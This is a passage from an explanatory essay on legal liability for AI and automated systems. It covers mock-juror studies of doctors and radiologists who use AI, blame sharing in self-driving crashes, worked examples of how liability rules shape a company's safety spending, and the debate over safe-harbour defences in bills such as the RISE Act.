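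Britain's scheme would not have covered either crash. Herzberg died during a test with a safety driver, and Autopilot in 2019 was a driver-assistance system that needed constant supervision, so neither car could have been authorised to drive itself. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the Key Largo collision. If a self-driving car did that, the person in the seat would have no time to react but would still be blamed under a rule based only on who was in control at the moment of impact. The British rules avoid this by giving that person a period to take over.

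### How mock jurors judge doctors

A doctor who uses a decision-support system risks blame both for ignoring good advice and for following bad advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how lay people judge each mistake. They gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story in which an AI system advises a doctor on a drug dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version, and participants judged whether the doctor's decision was reasonable.

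When the AI recommended standard care, participants blamed doctors less for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce blame. Participants seem to have considered both whether the doctor provided standard care and whether the doctor agreed with the AI. These judgments are less hostile to AI use than many doctors fear, but they give doctors little legal reason to try an unusual treatment even when the AI is right to recommend it.

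In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what it had found. The table gives the share of participants who sided with the patient, to the nearest percentage point.

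| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% | 65% |
| It missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| It found the problem | 73% | 79% |

When an AI found a problem that the radiologist missed, the radiologist's risk of losing the case was 14 to 17 percentage points higher than with no AI. An AI that missed it too gave the radiologist very little protection. A cautious radiologist might therefore follow up every alert, which would defeat the purpose of choosing an alert threshold to limit needless procedures.

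In the brain bleed case, support for the patient fell from 73% to about half when participants learned how often the AI's alerts were false alarms. In the earlier example, 300 of the model's 380 alerts were false, but a juror who hears only that "the computer found it" would think the doctor had ignored something close to proof. Hospitals should therefore record the alert threshold and false alarm rate that staff were working with. But disclosing error rates had a much weaker effect in the lung cancer case, so hospitals can't count on it.

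Real jurors hear both sides' experts and argue with each other before they decide, while these participants read a short story alone, so the studies are better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size in court. Lawmakers also can't assume that using AI will relieve doctors of liability. VentureBeat reports that the RISE Act, a US Senate bill, would protect some developers from lawsuits, but doctors and lawyers who use their products would remain liable.

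### Sharing blame between a driver and a car

In the experiments reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants assigned blame for imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A person and a machine shared control of the car, with one driving and the other able to step in. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more.

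The Tesla jury's 67% to 33% split fits that pattern, although one verdict proves little and McGee's conduct was unusually bad. If the pattern is general, companies that sell cars needing supervision may pay for less than their real share of the harm, and drivers may become "moral crumple zones", taking blame that belongs to the company. This is because a human mistake nearly always comes just before the crash and is easier to picture than a software decision an engineer made three years earlier.

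By contrast, *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) found that people judged a crash more harshly when the automation caused it than when the human driver did. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns crashes where both made mistakes, because Liu and Du compared crashes where only one was at fault. Fully driverless taxis could therefore attract more blame than their safety record justifies, and driver-assistance systems less. A company might keep a human in the driving seat to avoid blame, even where this did not improve safety.

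### How liability changes the risk a company runs

A company that cares only about money will choose the level of safety that minimises

safety spending + (injuries × harm per injury × share of the harm it pays for).

Suppose a taxi company can choose between four levels of safety, and each injury does £1 million of harm. The last three columns show its total yearly cost under different rules.

| Safety spending | Injuries a year | Pays for all harm | Pays for 30% of harm | Pays for all harm, but nothing at 10 injuries or fewer |
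|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 20 | £20m | £6m | £20m |
| £4m | 10 | £14m | £7m | £4m |
| £5.5m | 7 | £12.5m | £7.6m | £5.5m |
| £10.5m | 5 | £15.5m | £12m | £10.5m |

If the company pays for all the harm, it spends £5.5 million and injures seven people. If it pays for only 30%, perhaps because most victims can't prove their case or don't sue, its cheapest choice is to spend nothing and injure 20. This shortfall is one argument for punitive damages. If only three victims in ten win, multiplying their awards by 10/3 brings the company's costs back to those in the first column.

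The last column shows what happens if the company owes nothing as long as it keeps injuries to a threshold of ten. It spends £4 million to reduce injuries to exactly ten, then stops. Another £1.5 million would have prevented three more injuries, worth £3 million, but the company has no financial reason to spend it.

A defence can also improve safety if the courts are weak. Suppose the company pays for 30% of the harm when it misses the threshold and nothing when it meets it. Spending nothing on safety costs the company £6 million a year and meeting the threshold costs £4 million, so it meets the threshold and causes ten injuries instead of 20. A regulator could get the same result by banning taxis that miss the threshold, without reducing victims' compensation.

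Liability works worst for catastrophes. Suppose a developer is worth £50 billion and its model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of doing £1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is £1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most £50 million a year. Tsalidis argues in the bill on catastrophic harm that no individual victim or business using a model could absorb or insure losses on that scale. Strict liability gives victims a right to compensation, but the developer may not have the money to pay it. Preventing these harms therefore has to depend mainly on a limit that a regulator enforces before release.

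### Whether meeting the threshold should be a defence

The case for a defence is strongest when the public had a real say in setting the limit. A company that asked a representative panel how much risk was acceptable, accepted the answer and stayed within it could fairly complain if a jury later called the same risk unreasonable. Juries also see only the person a system hurt. If driverless taxis cut injuries in a city from 100 a year to 20, the 20 people injured could sue, but nobody would know who had been spared.

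Supporters of strict liability reply that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, and that developers can afford this if their system's benefits exceed its harms. The Institute for Law & AI makes this argument in a commentary on California's rules. The argument is persuasive where the company can charge for the benefits. But a taxi company can't charge the 80 people it didn't hit, so full liability could discourage a technology that makes the streets safer, particularly if human drivers' victims often go without full compensation.

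The institute argues against a defence for complying with a threshold because developers should ask what would make their systems safe, rather than what the rules require. A threshold is also out of date as soon as someone discovers a new danger, and the company will usually know first. If it is protected as long as it follows the rule, it has a reason not to look too hard for new dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wants liability for severe harms, with no "blanket safe harbor", to back up a proposed US system of testing before release, partly because the testing agency might not keep up.

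A liability defence is much harder to justify when the company writes the safety standard. SB 3444, a bill before the Illinois General Assembly, would make a developer's protection from liability depend on publishing a safety protocol and following it before release. The RISE Act would instead protect developers in exchange for transparency. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which advised on the RISE Act, tentatively endorses it but worries that a company could accept liability and keep its specifications secret. Neither bill requires anyone to ask the people at risk how much harm they would accept.

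Existing law mostly treats safety rules as a minimum. Under the EU's directive, breaking a mandatory safety requirement can lead a court to presume a defect, but following the rules is a defence only if the rules themselves made the product defective. American carmakers that meet federal vehicle standards can still face product liability claims. The British insurer has to pay the cyclist even if the taxi met every safety standard.

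It is probably best to separate punishment from compensation. If a public body set the risk threshold with the people affected, and the company met it and disclosed what it knew, that should usually protect the company from punitive damages and its staff from prosecution. It should also count as evidence of reasonable care. But the victim should still be able to claim compensation, because when a panel accepts a small risk for everyone, that doesn't mean the one person who gets hurt should bear the whole loss.

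Paying that person need not be expensive. In the earlier example, the grid controller's power cuts would kill an average of 0.04 ventilator patients a year. If the operator paid each bereaved family £2 million regardless of fault, the average cost would be £80,000 a year, or 8p for each of the region's million customers.
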